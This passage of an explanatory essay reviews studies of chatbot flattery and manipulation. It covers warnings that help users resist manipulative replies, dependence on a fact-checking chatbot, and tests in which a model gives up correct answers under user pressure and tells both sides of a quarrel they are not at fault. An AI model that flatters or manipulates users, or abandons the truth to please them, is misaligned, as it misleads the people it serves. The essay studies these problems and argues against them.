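| A briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
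| The same briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. In the control group, half chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel because the chatbot had described it more warmly. With those warnings, 13% did so.

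The experiment was too small to show whether a well-timed warning works better than a lesson beforehand, or whether requiring a reply makes the warning less effective. Each group had only 30 people, and the differences among the four kinds of help were not significant. The briefings reduced compliance by about 12 percentage points, compared with 18 for the best warnings, but a larger trial could easily find them equally effective.

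The warnings worked without making people better at spotting the tactics. Participants could click on any reply they found manipulative, but 80% never clicked on any of the ten manipulative replies. They clicked on only 4% of the flattering replies and followed the chatbot's suggestion after 77% of them. A warning might therefore help people resist flattery that they wouldn't recognize even after a lesson.

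But a user who rejected every suggestion would have had a perfect score, so the results can't show whether the warnings improved people's judgment. About a third of the alerts in the successful group appeared on replies where the researchers had planted nothing. People may learn to ignore alerts on harmless replies, as web users learned to ignore certificate warnings. The trip to Paris was also hypothetical, and participants weren't spending their own money.

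A detector also creates burdens. It has to read private conversations, and someone has to make sure that it isn't steering people itself. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want it to run on the user's device, but their prototype sent conversations to a model they hosted. Someone also has to install it. The people who install one voluntarily will probably be those who already distrust chatbots, and a company that profits from steering its customers has little reason to provide one.

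### When help replaces the skill

Tools that protect people can also leave them less able to protect themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and their images were real or AI-generated. Participants gave a first opinion on each item, then discussed it with a GPT-4o chatbot that searched the web and argued for the right answer. They then judged new items without its help.

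MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that people's accuracy rose by 21% when they used the chatbot. In tests without it after each session, accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, mostly because people missed more fakes. About a quarter of participants felt they were improving while their performance declined.

People may not have lost a skill. They also judged some items before each conversation with the chatbot, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly over the month, though it should have fallen if their ability had declined. Perhaps they made less effort right after the chatbot had been doing the work for them. Boredom or harder items could also explain some of the decline, because all the participants used the chatbot and the items differed at each stage. It is clearer that a month of being corrected did not measurably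 improve people's ability to spot fakes by themselves.

Participants also had no reason to stay alert, because before the study began Rani and colleagues had removed the six items that their system got wrong. Relying on the chatbot for every decision was therefore sensible, and would have hurt participants only when the chatbot was unavailable or wrong.

The chatbot's style may matter. Conversations in which it asked guiding questions were associated with better detection later, while direct answers were associated with more dependence. People weren't randomly assigned to these styles, so the link may only mean that more engaged people had more searching conversations. But it fits Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's distinction between nudging and boosting. A detector that labels a reply as flattering works like a nudge, while one that prompts the user to consider what the other person in a quarrel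 would say gives her practice at something she can do alone. The second approach takes longer, and people may like it less.

### Why a more honest chatbot can be less popular

Changing the model would spare users and designers much of this effort. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o within days, which shows that a developer can act quickly. But a developer that wants to reduce flattery further has to consider how customers will react.

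Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Standing instructions told one version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, another to be gently supportive, and a third to agree even at the expense of the facts. The fourth had no special instructions. They tested how well each version kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. They then had 200 Americans each discuss subjects such as a four-day workweek with one of the versions and rate it from 1 to 5.

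| Version | Right answers after pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Gently supportive | 44.7% |
| Always agreeing | 8.7% |

People rated the most accurate version lowest. Compared with the ordinary version, it scored 0.78 points lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. A developer would therefore have gained little approval by adding flattery to this model, but lost some by removing the flattery it already had. This could lead a company to leave a moderately flattering chatbot unchanged even if nobody there wants flattery.

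The ratings don't show that people prefer falsehoods. Participants discussed matters of opinion, so most never saw the model defend a correct answer, and the accuracy scores come from a separate test. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree. If people disliked the tone, developers could change it and keep the accuracy. Schwardmann's experiments, where people did not prefer more flattering advice, give some reason for hope. An experiment that varied warmth and agreement separately would show whether developers have to choose between honesty and popularity.

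The accurate version also didn't clearly help people more than the other versions. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the four versions. Those who used the accurate one added more words than those who used the gently supportive one, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly across the versions. In the discussions, people's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of conversations with the accurate version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. That may be a benefit, but users are unlikely to give a company credit for it.

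### What only one of them can do

Some work has to stay with the user because only she has the information. If she asks a chatbot about her roommate, for example, only she can tell it why the roommate paid the rent late. Only she can decide how much the answer matters to her, or call a friend who knows them both. She is also the only one who can act when the chatbot's owner wants to deceive her. Literacy training can help with all of this, while a better model can at most ask her for what she has left out.

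Designers know things about a product that users can only guess. For example, a bank knows whether it told its chatbot to promote a fund, while a detector has to infer this from the chatbot's wording and sometimes gets it wrong. Only the bank can reliably disclose the instruction or withdraw it. The bank can also show the fees next to the recommendation, so that thousands of customers don't each have to look them up. A literacy course is a poor substitute, because customers would still have to work out what the bank already knows.

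Developers can see patterns that don't show up in any single conversation. Naveed and Fain gave each version of their model 1,591 quarrels twice, told once from each side. The ordinary version told both people that they weren't at fault in 24.6% of the quarrels. Sometimes that may be fair, but a user who sees only her own reply can't tell whether the chatbot would have said the same to the other person. A developer can run this test before releasing a model, but training can't give a user the other side of the quarrel, which she would need to run it herself.

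Designers can't fully correct a model's tendency to flatter. Instructions to put accuracy first only reduced the share of quarrels in which the model cleared both people from 24.6% to 19.4%, while instructions to agree raised it to 62.7%. The test covered one small model and one wording of each instruction. If the pattern holds more generally, though, a company that builds on someone else's model can make it much more flattering but only slightly less so, and most of the improvement has to come from how the developer trains it.

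A developer that makes this improvement alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Lawmakers could remove that disadvantage by requiring every large developer to run such a test and publish the result. This would protect even users who don't know that AI can flatter them.
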